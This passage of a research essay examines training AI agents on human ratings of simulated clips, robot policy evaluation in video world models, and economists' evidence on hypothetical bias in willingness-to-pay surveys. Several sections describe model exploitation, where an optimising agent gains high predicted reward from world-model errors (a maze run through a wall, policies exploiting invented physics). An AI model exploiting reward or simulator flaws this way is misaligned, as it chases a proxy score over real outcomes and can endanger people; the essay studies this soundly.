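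The researchers also changed some of the answers at random to see how many errors the method could tolerate. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the DROPJ car still stayed almost entirely on the road. But the method failed once more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. It could therefore fail if people judged safety differently on a screen than in real life in about one such case in seven. Real differences might do more or less damage than random ones, because they would probably lean in one direction.

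### Why the game's own score can't replace the rater

Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that the game's own scoring rule, the usual substitute for a human rater, doesn't work for clips from a learned simulator. The racing game awards points for new patches of road, which requires a record of where the car is and which patches it has crossed. A generated clip is only a series of predicted pictures and has no such record.

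A person can still make a reasonable guess from the pictures. The patches were hardly visible in the generated clips, so the rater labelling single moments for ReQueST used clues such as whether the car was accelerating to decide if it had reached a new one. This is a good reason to use real people in these experiments, but the researchers have no record against which to check a rater's guess, such as whether a grey smear was "really" road.

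### Whether the ratings carried over

Both studies measured success in the original game by counting things such as apples, patches of road and falls. Good results are indirect evidence that the ratings carried over to the real game. If the raters had regularly mistaken grass for road in the generated clips, the car could hardly have stayed on the road in the real game. But the results also depended on the simulator, the planning method and the researchers' choices, such as the bonus for apples and the weights for safety, so an agent could do well despite poor ratings or badly despite good ones.

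Neither study had the same people rate matched real and generated clips, though Rahtz and colleagues already had suitable material. To show how accurate their simulator was, they started it from a real scene, ran the same 300 actions in the simulator and the real arena, and put the pictures side by side. If a contractor had sketched both versions, the difference between the curves would have shown how much the simulator's faults affected the rating. The contractor would also have needed to sketch some clips twice, because one person's curves vary even for the same clip.

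Even this test would have measured perception more than values. The contractors marked how close the agent was to an apple or a hazard, but the researchers had already decided what each distance was worth. Contractors had to draw −10 for falling off the edge, whatever they thought of it. The DROPJ questions leave slightly more room for opinion, but the instructions still describe "correct" answers, such as preferring the car that covers more distance. The two raters disagreed most in cases that these rules didn't settle.

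The trained reward models may also have learned fairly simple visual rules. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their car still drove well when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They suggest that the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. A rule like this can work even if the simulator is poor. When they built a simulator from only 25 recorded games instead of 600, it could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car trained with it still drove fairly well. But a simulator that poor probably wouldn't work for judgments that depend on detail, such as whether a car passed a cyclist too closely.

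Robotics researchers have come closer to a matched test. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), which uses generated video to evaluate the models that control robots, annotators viewed real and generated runs in random order, without source labels. They recorded whether the robot met the criteria for following the instruction, lifting the object and placing it. This design is well suited to testing whether people see the same events in both kinds of video, but the annotators did not rate how good or bad those events were.

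A person can also describe a clip accurately and still be wrong about what the robot would do. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, uses the term "outcome preservation" for the requirement that a generated run end in the same success or failure as the real one. A realistic appearance does not guarantee this. In *Dream.exe* (2026), people's ratings of how physically plausible generated robot videos looked had almost no correlation with task success (r = −0.03).

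*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested outcome preservation with three volunteers, who watched generated clips of robot actions without seeing the real outcomes. Fifteen of the actions had failed in reality. In the clips from one world model, a majority of the volunteers judged that 8 of the 15 had succeeded. After the researchers repaired the model, the number fell to zero. The volunteers could have answered "unclear" but never did, so letting people skip confusing clips, as DROPJ does, would not have caught these errors.

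## When the simulated world is wrong

Even when people see a generated clip clearly and judge it exactly as they would judge the real event, their judgments can train the wrong behaviour if the event could never happen. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate this with a maze example that includes a three-step run through a wall and a seven-step run along the corridors.

Suppose the rater gives 10 points for reaching the goal and takes off 1 for every step. The run through the wall is then worth 7 and the run along the corridors 3. With a difference of 4, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the rater, answering sincerely, will choose the shortcut about 98% of the time.

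However, an agent's choice depends on how good each outcome is and how likely each action is to produce it. The rater judged only the outcomes, and the world model supplied the likelihoods. In the real maze, a wall blocks the shortcut, so after seven steps the agent has lost 7 points and made no progress, while the corridors would have earned it 3. With the same values, the rater therefore prefers the shortcut by 4 points on the screen and the corridors by 10 points in the maze.

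Model exploitation occurs when an agent gains high predicted reward from errors in the world model. It does more damage than ordinary inaccuracy because a program that searches for the highest predicted reward tends to find the errors that raise it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a deployed robotaxi that acted on a wrong model. Its software failed to model a pedestrian trapped under the car, and it drove on, dragging the person along.

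ReQueST searches for runs with high predicted reward, so it might well find the run through the wall, and a user who thinks only about the task will approve it. If the user notices the wall and gives the run a low rating, the label won't record why. The reward model might then learn that reaching the goal quickly is bad, while the mistake in the world model would remain.

### Asking which run is more realistic

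Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking which run is more physically realistic and using the answer to correct the world model instead of the reward model. The same rater would now probably pick the seven-step run.

They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the reward with the trajectory's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives it:

ℓ(A) = log T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + log T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + …

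T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the predicted probability that action a₀ in state s₀ leads to state s₁. The difference between ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) gives the probability that a person finds run A more realistic than run B.

ReQueST uses a similar quantity to keep its queries believable, but there the user's answers never change it.

Suppose an agent tries to walk through a wall. The world model gives a 70% chance that it comes out on the other side and a 30% chance that it stays put. For a single step, the formula predicts that a person will find staying put more realistic 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 30% of the time. The person picks staying put, so the penalty is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. Training reduces the penalty by making the crossing less likely in the world model. When the chance of staying put reaches 95%, the penalty is only about 0.05, and an agent that plans with the model has much less reason to try the shortcut.

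One comparison provides little information for correcting a world model, because the model has to predict a complete next state, while a reward model outputs a single number. The world model also already predicts the results of most randomly chosen moves well, so RENEW concentrates on moves where the model is uncertain. It trains three copies of the model and measures how much their predictions differ, much as ReQueST does with reward models. It starts more queries from the states where the predictions differ most, retrains on the answers and measures again.

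Using random queries, the researchers needed about a million labels to train a world model from scratch that matched ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. In a 10×10 maze, the original model predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. Training it on 1,600 labels raised this to 93.2% with random queries and 97.2% with RENEW's queries. In a 20×20 maze, RENEW's advantage was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2% for random queries.

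Random queries made the model worse at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, apparently because training on inaccurate imagined moves overwrote correct predictions. RENEW improved the model's performance. But in two tasks with continuous motion, random queries did better than RENEW at the setting where both methods performed best.

A program supplied all of these labels by comparing each candidate with the true next state and picking the one with the smaller error, so the experiments didn't test the claim that people can easily do this. The claim is plausible for walls. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite research showing that even infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, and a benchmark in which people made 67,000 annotations of generated videos. But the program could choose between two wrong predictions when one was only slightly closer to the truth, and a person might not notice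 the difference. The researchers measured how accurate the world model became, which doesn't directly show whether an agent trained inside it would stop exploiting its errors.

Even very good raters could catch only the errors that look wrong. Someone has to run the real robot to find a grip that looks normal in the clip but would have slipped in reality.

### Testing robots inside generated video

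Robotics researchers now make this comparison on a large scale, mainly to test new policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, with fewer slow and sometimes dangerous trials on hardware. The policy starts with a picture of a scene and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate". It outputs a few movements, the world model generates the video that should follow, and the policy chooses its next movements from the new images. A person or an AI model then judges from the clip whether the robot succeeded. Researchers repeat this over many scenes and compare the imagined success rate with the real one.

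Because the policy responds to generated pictures, one error can lead it somewhere the real robot would never have gone. One mode of *SC3-Eval* avoids this by replaying the movements the real robot made.

The judges decide only whether the robot did the task or how far it got, so these tests cover the accuracy of the clips and of the judging, but not how much people like what the robot did or how they would rate it in person.

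Two of the three main ways researchers compare simulated and real results are Pearson's correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the relationship between the simulated and real success rates is to a straight line. The MMRV measures mistakes in the ranking. Each policy's violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The MMRV is the average of these violations. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 20% of the time and the simulator swaps the top two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the MMRV is about 0.07.

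Researchers can also compare the simulated success rates directly with the real ones. A simulator that halved every rate would have a perfect correlation and a perfect ranking, but its rate would be 40% for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time.

### Correlations and rankings

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show. They tested eight policies in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people marked each eight-second clip as a success or a failure. The simulated success rates correlated strongly with the real ones and ranked the policies accurately.

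The researchers also used an image editor to change the scenes, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the simulator predicted that extra soft toys on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object most. Real trials supported this (r = 0.86, MMRV = 0.06). However, all the policies they compared did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made it hard to tell the policies apart.

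In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) tested a product of their own company, Runway. About ten people rated each of 1,450 clips for how much progress the robot had made. Across eight policies, the ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with real scores and an MMRV of 0.033. The best and worst policies were ranked correctly, with small mistakes among the six in between. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports an even higher correlation, 0.989, for eight policies judged by an AI model, and a rank correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of real trials.

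These figures are for whole policies, so many errors on individual tasks average out. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) presented an early version of a system now called WorldGym. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the later version, gives a correlation of 0.78 when each point is one policy on one task. GPT-4o judged the clips. WorldGym ranked all three policies correctly, although two were nearly tied in reality.

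Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, ran the same tasks in five other world models, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.62 when the models refined each picture in ten steps. With two steps, which takes less computation, three of the five models ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, although on the real robot OpenVLA succeeds about 71% of the time and Octo 20%. The other two models, which the researchers had trained to make the next picture easier to predict, ranked the two policies correctly.

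### Success rates that are too low or too high

The later version of WorldGym estimated average success rates quite well. The early version did much worse, though its developers could check it only against LIBERO, a conventional simulator with hand-written physics. The table gives both sets of results. The last two rows are averages across LIBERO's groups of tasks.

| Policy and where it ran | Actual success | Success in the world model |
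|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, real robot | 70.6% | 67.4% |
| Octo, real robot | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| RT-1-X, real robot | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | about 67% | about 42% |
| OpenVLA with noise added to its movements, LIBERO | 9% | 50% |

Quevedo and colleagues found that the early model underestimated the success of the ordinary policy, whose recordings were part of its training data. When they added random noise to the movements, the model overestimated success at every noise level. The ranking held among the groups of tasks and, separately, among the noise levels. But in the last two rows, a policy that nearly always fails scores higher than one that succeeds two times in three. The estimate for the noisy policy is rough (its standard error is 15 points), so the reversal could be chance, but the model's scores still failed to show a real gap of nearly 60 points.

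This is a serious problem for training, because a learning agent keeps trying movements that were rare in the world model's training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A high correlation for eight existing policies is therefore weaker evidence about a new policy, especially one trained in the same simulator.

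The errors can also be larger for bad policies than for good ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared people's labels for generated clips of two-armed robots with results from a conventional simulator. The standard world models tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. On the line fitted to those results, a true success rate of 10% appears as about 18%, while 90% appears as 91%. The paper's own world model reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

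Choromanski and colleagues found the opposite, with lower success rates in the Veo simulator than on the real robot. So developers can't apply one correction to every simulator.

### Errors by the judge

Some of the difference comes from the AI judge. Scardecchia and Yang checked Claude Opus 5.5 on 48 real episodes that people had labelled. It agreed with them on 42, including all 24 successes, but called six of the 24 failures successes. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with people on 78 of 100 real clips. It more often made the opposite mistake, calling about a third of the successes failures, but it also called about a tenth of the failures successes.

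If a policy succeeds exactly half the time and the simulator is perfect, the measured success rate at these error rates would be 62.5% with the Claude judge and 38% with the GPT-5 judge. The two checks used different videos, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models, but it shows how much a judge's errors can distort the measured rate even when the simulated videos are accurate.

A yes-or-no verdict also hides the cause of a failure. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up the right object, which then vanishes from the generated video. The robot never places it, so the judge records a failure, although the policy did nothing wrong. The researchers therefore have an AI judge score the robot's progress from 0 to 5 using the fixed cameras, and look for simulator errors in the view from the robot's wrist. Like Bhamidipaty and colleagues, they assess how well the robot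 did separately from whether the video is believable.

### Objects that appear and vanish

The clips fail most often where the robot touches things. Choromanski and colleagues report difficulty with contact, particularly with small objects, and show a clip in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. In clips from Quevedo and colleagues, an orange disappears and another object changes into something else. Rahtz and colleagues had already seen the same kind of fault in their arena, where the simulator generated red blocks that weren't there.

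Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the recordings contain far more frames of an arm moving through the air than of it handling an object, which would explain why their world model follows the arm so well. But success usually depends on the moment of contact, so the judge often most needs the least reliable part of the clip.

Generated clips can still reveal real dangers. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. In the generated videos, the robot's gripper touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and the robot closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. They repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. A few confirmed examples aren't enough to estimate how often such warnings are false or how many dangers the simulator misses, but a warning that someone can check on hardware is useful even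 if the simulator is unreliable.

### Training on imagined success

Training gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the simulator than testing does. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, let a policy practise inside WorldGym, with GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts on the generated clips as the only reward. If the policy had mostly learned to exploit errors in the video or the verdicts, it should have failed on a real robot. They tested it on four tasks, with 50 real trials of each:

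| Task | Before this training | After training in WorldGym | After training in a conventional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 72% | 32% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 78% | 40% |

The gains on the eggplant tasks are strong evidence that success in a world model can carry over to a real robot, and the policy hadn't practised those exact tasks. Success inside the world model rose from 58% to 74%, but on a different set of tasks, so we can't tell how much of that improvement carried over.

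How the policy learned from the clips also mattered. When Sharma and colleagues instead trained it to imitate imagined clips that an AI judge had marked as successes, it did slightly better on the eggplant tasks, but its success rate at opening the drawer fell from 40% to 30%. They suggest that this method may be more vulnerable to invented events and wrong verdicts.

They also collected about 100 real recordings of each task and used them to update the world model. Further practice in the updated model raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 95%. They still warn that policies may exploit physics that exists only in the model, and they recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses a policy trained this way where a mistake could be dangerous.

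## Willingness to pay: stated amounts and real payments

People who rate simulated clips usually have nothing at stake, like people who answer a survey about prices. Economists can measure the resulting hypothetical bias by asking one group of shoppers what they would pay for a pint of strawberries, offering to sell the strawberries to another group, and comparing the first group's answers with what the second group pays.

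Economists mostly want to value goods that nobody can buy, such as a clean coastline. People may value a coastline even if they never go there, and economists call this passive-use value. They estimate it with contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay for the good if they could. A careful survey describes a problem, a government plan to deal with it, and how households would pay, usually through a tax or a utility bill. Some surveys then ask for the most the person would pay. Others name a cost, which varies at random from person to person, and ask for a yes or no answer.

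With yes/no questions nobody states an amount, so researchers have to infer one from the pattern of answers. They often use the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × cost)))

Support falls as the cost rises, so b is negative. Half of the people say yes when the cost is −a/b, and researchers often take this as the typical willingness to pay. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025), where "SBC" stands for single binary choice, the yes/no question, includes a textbook example about turning farmland back into wetland for migrating birds. With a = 2.80 and b = −0.14, the estimate is $20.

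Developers of reward models infer the strength of a preference from a set of choices, much as economists infer willingness to pay from people's answers at different costs, and the economists' experience isn't very encouraging. In 120 real data sets, Whitehead and colleagues found that support was greater at the higher cost in 22% of the comparisons between two costs, perhaps because few people had answered at each one. Different formulas also often gave very different estimates of willingness to pay from the same answers.

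### From an oil spill to an expert panel

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The state paid for a contingent valuation survey, and Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) reported the results to its attorney general in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. They estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, contrasts this with an estimate of $4 million for lost recreation days in the area, so nearly all of the estimated damage came from survey answers. Exxon settled for about $3 billion, including its spending on the spill response.

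Exxon had also hired economists, who presented their research at a conference and concluded that the method was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules on damages from oil spills, then asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to examine it. In January 1993 the panel cautiously supported the method, provided that surveys met demanding guidelines. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) preferred a yes/no vote to an open-ended question. They argued that people rarely have to price a public good in everyday life, and that a high figure is "a costless way to make a point".

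The panel also discussed the few experiments that had used real money. In one, researchers asked some people whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked others for an actual donation. More people said they would donate than did, but among those who said yes, the amounts were similar in both groups. The hypothetical question therefore inflated the number of donors much more than the size of their donations. This counts slightly against the panel's preference for yes/no questions, although deciding whether to donate isn't the same as voting on a tax that everyone must pay.

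### How much people overstate

Economists have since pooled the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. The usual measure is the stated amount divided by the real one, so a ratio of 2 means that people said they would pay twice what they actually paid.

In 2001 the economists List and Gallet pooled 29 studies and concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about 3. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2003), Murphy, Allen and colleagues re-examined that data, then assembled their own with stricter inclusion rules. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020), Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods. In *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (2019), Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues were mainly interested in health but searched the literature on every kind of good.

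| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Stated amount ÷ real amount |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, 58 observations | about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 observations | median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 effect sizes | about 1.21 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | simple average 3.2, weighted average 1.79 |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the ratios are averaged. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8. The median is 1.35, but the 8 pulls the mean up to 2.61. The real data are similarly skewed. In the published version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues report ratios from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said, to 25. The 3.2 from Kanya and colleagues is a simple average of the 84 comparisons that reported mean amounts. Their lower figure gives more weight to precise results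 and covers only the 54 comparisons with enough information for this weighting.

The results also depend on which studies are included. Murphy and colleagues found coding errors in List and Gallet's data, though correcting them made little difference to the conclusions. They also found two ratios above 25, both from a single study that asked people how much they would accept to give something up. That study used an open-ended question for the hypothetical amount and an auction for the real one, so the two amounts differed in question format as well as in whether the money was real. Murphy and colleagues limited their own analysis to studies that asked what people would pay and used the same question format for both amounts.

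This problem is particularly bad in health research. Kanya and colleagues found 36 comparisons for health goods, mostly preventive ones such as treated mosquito nets, and 90% of them used different forms of question for the stated and real amounts. Only nine reported averages for both, with a mean ratio of 1.75. The weighted figure of 1.49 comes from four comparisons in one study. This is weak evidence that people are more accurate about health goods than about other goods, though they may well be.

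### Which goods and which questions

Surveys about public goods, which everyone shares, seem to produce more overstatement than surveys about private ones. In Kanya and colleagues' data, the average ratio of stated to real amounts was 4.92 for purely public goods and 2.49 for purely private ones. They describe an experiment on protecting rainforest in which men said they would give $72.22 on average but gave $6.14, while women said $27.97 but gave $3.23. List and Gallet had also found less bias for private goods, and the result held up when Murphy and colleagues checked it. In the newer data, however, Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence of it, which depended on what else they included in the analysis.

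Real payments for public goods can also be misleadingly low. Someone who values the rainforest highly may still give nothing if other people's donations would protect it anyway. Carson argues that such a person has good reason to promise money in a survey, to encourage the organisers to go ahead, and then let others pay. On this view, some of the measured bias is strategic, and the stated amount may be closer than the payment to how much the person values the rainforest. People who rate driving clips have no such reason to exaggerate, so the large ratios for public goods may overstate the bias in their ratings.

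The form of the question also affects the answers, but researchers don't agree which form is best. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose from options, such as yes or no, than when they named a figure. They suggest that choosing makes people think harder about the alternatives. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias in indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices between products, than in direct questions about price. They had expected the opposite, because most of their field, marketing, assumed that indirect methods were more accurate.

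*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) shows how much the form of a question can change people's answers. Exxon paid for the research, which included a survey of shoppers about a plan to reduce the damage from oil spills. When the researchers asked people to name an amount, 3% named $1,000 or more. When they asked other shoppers whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes. The two results can't both be right, but nobody had to pay, so the survey doesn't show which is nearer the truth.

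Choosing between two clips is more like the indirect methods. People may find choosing easier than scoring, but the evidence on prices is too mixed to show that this makes choices safer than scores, at least for measuring the strength of a preference.

The ratio may also rise with the stated amount. According to a curve that Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data, people who say they would pay $7.18 would really pay $3.89, a ratio of about 1.8, and people who say $26.55 would really pay $10.24, a ratio of about 2.6. Part of this increase could be an artefact, because a study that happens to get unusually high answers will also have an unusually high ratio. But Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more valuable products.

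### Saving 2,000 birds or 200,000

The best-known result from the Exxon research raises a different problem. Desvousges and colleagues asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta about waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States where migrating waterfowl landed and died. The government could require companies to cover the ponds. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Each person then named the most they would pay. The researchers left out about 29% of the answers, including protests, extreme amounts and replies that weren't numbers.

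| Birds saved each year | Average amount | Median amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The average person was willing to pay 4 cents per bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the third. Most of the statistical tests showed no reliable difference between the total amounts. Economists call this insensitivity to scope, meaning that the answer barely changes with the amount of the good. A common explanation is that people are paying for a "warm glow", the feeling of supporting a good cause, and that saving 2,000 birds provides about as much of it as saving 200,000.

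Arrow and colleagues accepted that people might care less about each extra bird, but found it hard to see why someone would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 and nothing for the next 198,000.

Defenders of contingent valuation reasonably reply that the questionnaires also told people what share of the bird population was at risk. Carson points out that the three descriptions were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", which someone who cared about the population as a whole could sensibly treat as nearly the same. Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaska survey, later repeated the study at a shopping mall with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, and people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss. Carson also counted 30 tests in which different groups valued smaller and larger versions of a good and gave higher amounts for the larger one. In two big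 in-person surveys, one about pollution off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation area in Australia, the amounts were nearly twice as high for the larger version.

So insensitivity to scope isn't inevitable. But a survey passes this kind of test if respondents offer reliably more for the larger good, even if the increase is far too small. Passing therefore shows that people rank the goods correctly, but it doesn't show that they get the trade-offs right.

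Suppose a developer used the averages from the bird study as penalties, −80 for killing 2,000 birds and −88 for killing 200,000. The system must choose between a plan that is certain to kill 2,000 birds and one that has a 10% chance of killing 200,000. The expected penalty is −80 for the first plan and 0.1 × −88 = −8.8 for the second, so the system chooses the second, which on average kills 20,000 birds, ten times as many. The ratings put the two harms in the right order, but they make the penalty for the larger one only 10% greater when it kills 100 times as many birds.

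The same thing could happen when people rate clips one at a time. Someone who sees a car knock over a traffic cone might rate it −8, and someone who sees a car hit a row of parked bicycles might rate it −10, because both have simply seen bad driving. The scale may also end at −10, as it did for the contractors in Rahtz and colleagues' arena, so anything worse can't get a lower rating.

Showing both clips to the same person should help with the order, but not with the size of the difference. Kevin Boyle, one of the bird researchers, makes a similar point in his foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues. He argues that a survey showing each person a single version is harder for people than a market, where they can normally see the alternatives side by side. Arrow and colleagues were wary of asking one person about harms of several sizes, because people would then give larger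 figures for larger harms simply to be consistent. This matters less for a reward model than for a court, as long as people would keep to the same order in real life.

Insensitivity to scope also has the opposite effect to the bias that grows with the stated amount. In the bird study, people gave too little extra weight to a larger harm, whereas the price data suggest that people exaggerate what they would pay, and do so more for expensive goods than for cheap ones. Both findings can be true, because the bird study compares different amounts of one good and the price data compare different goods. A developer can't tell from these results alone whether ratings of a serious harm would be too mild or too severe.

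### Whether people have a value to report

Critics of contingent valuation think inconsistent answers are a more basic problem than exaggerated ones. In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in *Contingent Valuation* that when there is no market to check people's answers against, the answers should at least be consistent with each other. They wanted surveys to pass an adding-up test. If someone would pay $30 to protect one lake and, having paid for that, another $20 to protect a second, they should be willing to pay $50 for both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed, and they concluded that the method wasn't suitable for assessing damages or for weighing costs against benefits.

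Eighteen years later, Hausman (2012) went further in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*. He thinks people often have no stable preferences about such goods and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He would give the surveys no weight in public decisions until researchers solve these problems.

Carson answered him in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He argues that a government that ignores surveys often ends up valuing things the public cares about at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. He thinks the adding-up test is too strict, because students in one experiment failed it with coffee and pizza. He also reports an analysis of 83 studies in which survey figures were, on average, 0.89 times the estimates based on what people do, such as how far they travel to a fishing spot. On hypothetical bias, he says that many of the experiments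 told people repeatedly that their answers would have no effect, whereas a good survey convinces them that the government may act on the results.

Carson had worked for the government in the Exxon case, and Hausman for Exxon. Other researchers have continued the argument. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) disputed Hausman's claims in *From Hopeless to Curious*, but said they were not trying to prove the method right, only to show that the question was still open.

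Carson's comparison with real behaviour is good evidence that survey answers mean something, but it covers goods that people use. Someone who goes fishing has some idea of what a fishing trip is worth. Hausman's objection is more convincing for things that people have never had to think about, and nobody can check survey answers about those things against behaviour.

The same distinction applies to ratings of AI behaviour. Most people have some experience of cars and can probably say consistently that driving onto the grass is bad, as the two raters in Kazantzidis and colleagues' study did. People are much more likely to invent an answer about releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. Unfortunately, developers also have the most reason to use hypothetical ratings in cases like this.

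Failing the adding-up test is less of a worry. A faithful signal only has to match people's real judgments, which may be inconsistent too. A person who fails the test with real pizza can fail it in the same way with imaginary pizza. It would then be hard to fit a reward model to the person's values, but not because the pizza was imaginary.

### Uniform and uneven bias

Suppose people do have stable values and only exaggerate them. Suppose also that a delivery vehicle can take a short cut across a marsh. The rater values the time saved at 10 units, the disturbance to nesting birds at −8, and staying put at 0. The short cut is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the vehicle should take it.

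Now suppose the rater doubles both the benefit and the damage on the screen. The benefit becomes 20 and the damage 16, which leaves 4, so the vehicle still takes the short cut despite a bias of 100%. If the rater instead judges the benefit accurately and exaggerates only the damage, by the median ratio of 1.35, the damage becomes 10.8. The total is then 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, so a bias of 35% reverses the decision and the vehicle stays where it is.

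In general, if the rater multiplies benefits by b and damage by d, the vehicle acts when

b × benefit > d × damage

or, put another way, when benefit ÷ damage is greater than d ÷ b. If b and d are equal, they cancel out, however large they are. In the example, benefit ÷ damage is 1.25, so the decision changes as soon as the rater exaggerates damage by more than 25% relative to benefit.

This error makes the vehicle too cautious, which may not do much harm. The opposite error is more worrying. If the real damage is 12 and the rater exaggerates only the benefit, by a factor of 1.35, the short cut is worth 13.5 − 12 = 1.5 on the screen but 10 − 12 = −2 in reality, so the vehicle drives through the marsh when it shouldn't.

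Research on prices gives some reason to expect the rater to exaggerate the damage and the benefit by different amounts, because a quick delivery is a private good and undisturbed birds are a public one. If the average ratios from Kanya and colleagues applied here (4.92 for public goods and 2.49 for private ones), the rater would exaggerate the damage about twice as much as the benefit, and the vehicle would not take any short cut whose damage was more than about half its benefit. Those averages come from very different studies, so they are unsuitable as a correction, but they do show that a difference large enough to reverse the decision is plausible.

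Uneven bias therefore matters more to a reward model than uniform bias. A court has to decide how many dollars a company must pay, so uniform bias matters to it too. Murphy and colleagues mention that NOAA suggested dividing hypothetical amounts by two. If people do state twice what they would pay, this would give the court the right sum, but halving every value in a reward model would not change any of the vehicle's decisions. To correct those decisions, a developer would need to know how much people exaggerate each kind of benefit and harm, and can't yet learn that from the meta-analyses.

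## Surveys checked against what people then did

Most experiments in those meta-analyses compare sums of money. Other researchers have compared survey answers with real decisions on the same matter, such as a vote on a local tax or an employer's reply to a job application. The best of these studies also show how people weigh one consideration against another, which is closer to what a reward model has to learn.

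### Two local referendums

In *Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003), the economist Christian Vossler and colleagues compared a survey with the result of a referendum in Corvallis, Oregon, on raising money for open space. How closely the two matched depended on how the researchers treated people who answered "undecided". The election results implied that the average household would pay $48.89. The survey implied $75.43, or 54% more, when the researchers left out the undecided, and $49.67 when they counted them as "no".

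The researchers needed the election result to learn that the second rule worked almost perfectly and that leaving out undecided people, an ordinary choice, inflated the estimate by half.

Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, compared survey answers, without recoding any, with votes in a later binding referendum on a public water supply for the village of North Scituate, Rhode Island. A village committee wanted to know whether an official referendum would be worth the expense, and Johnston surveyed residents before one was scheduled. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, report that 48.4% said yes at a cost of $250 per household each quarter. In the referendum, 45.7% voted yes. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69).

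Both comparisons use totals, so they can't show whether each person did what they had said. If ten people switched from yes to no and ten others switched the opposite way, the totals would still match. Each referendum also concerned a single proposal, so we can learn little from it about what made people support the proposal.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, residents of some Swiss municipalities voted by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. A leaflet gave voters a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and how well the person had integrated. Researchers used the leaflets and vote results for thousands of applicants to estimate how much each detail changed the vote.

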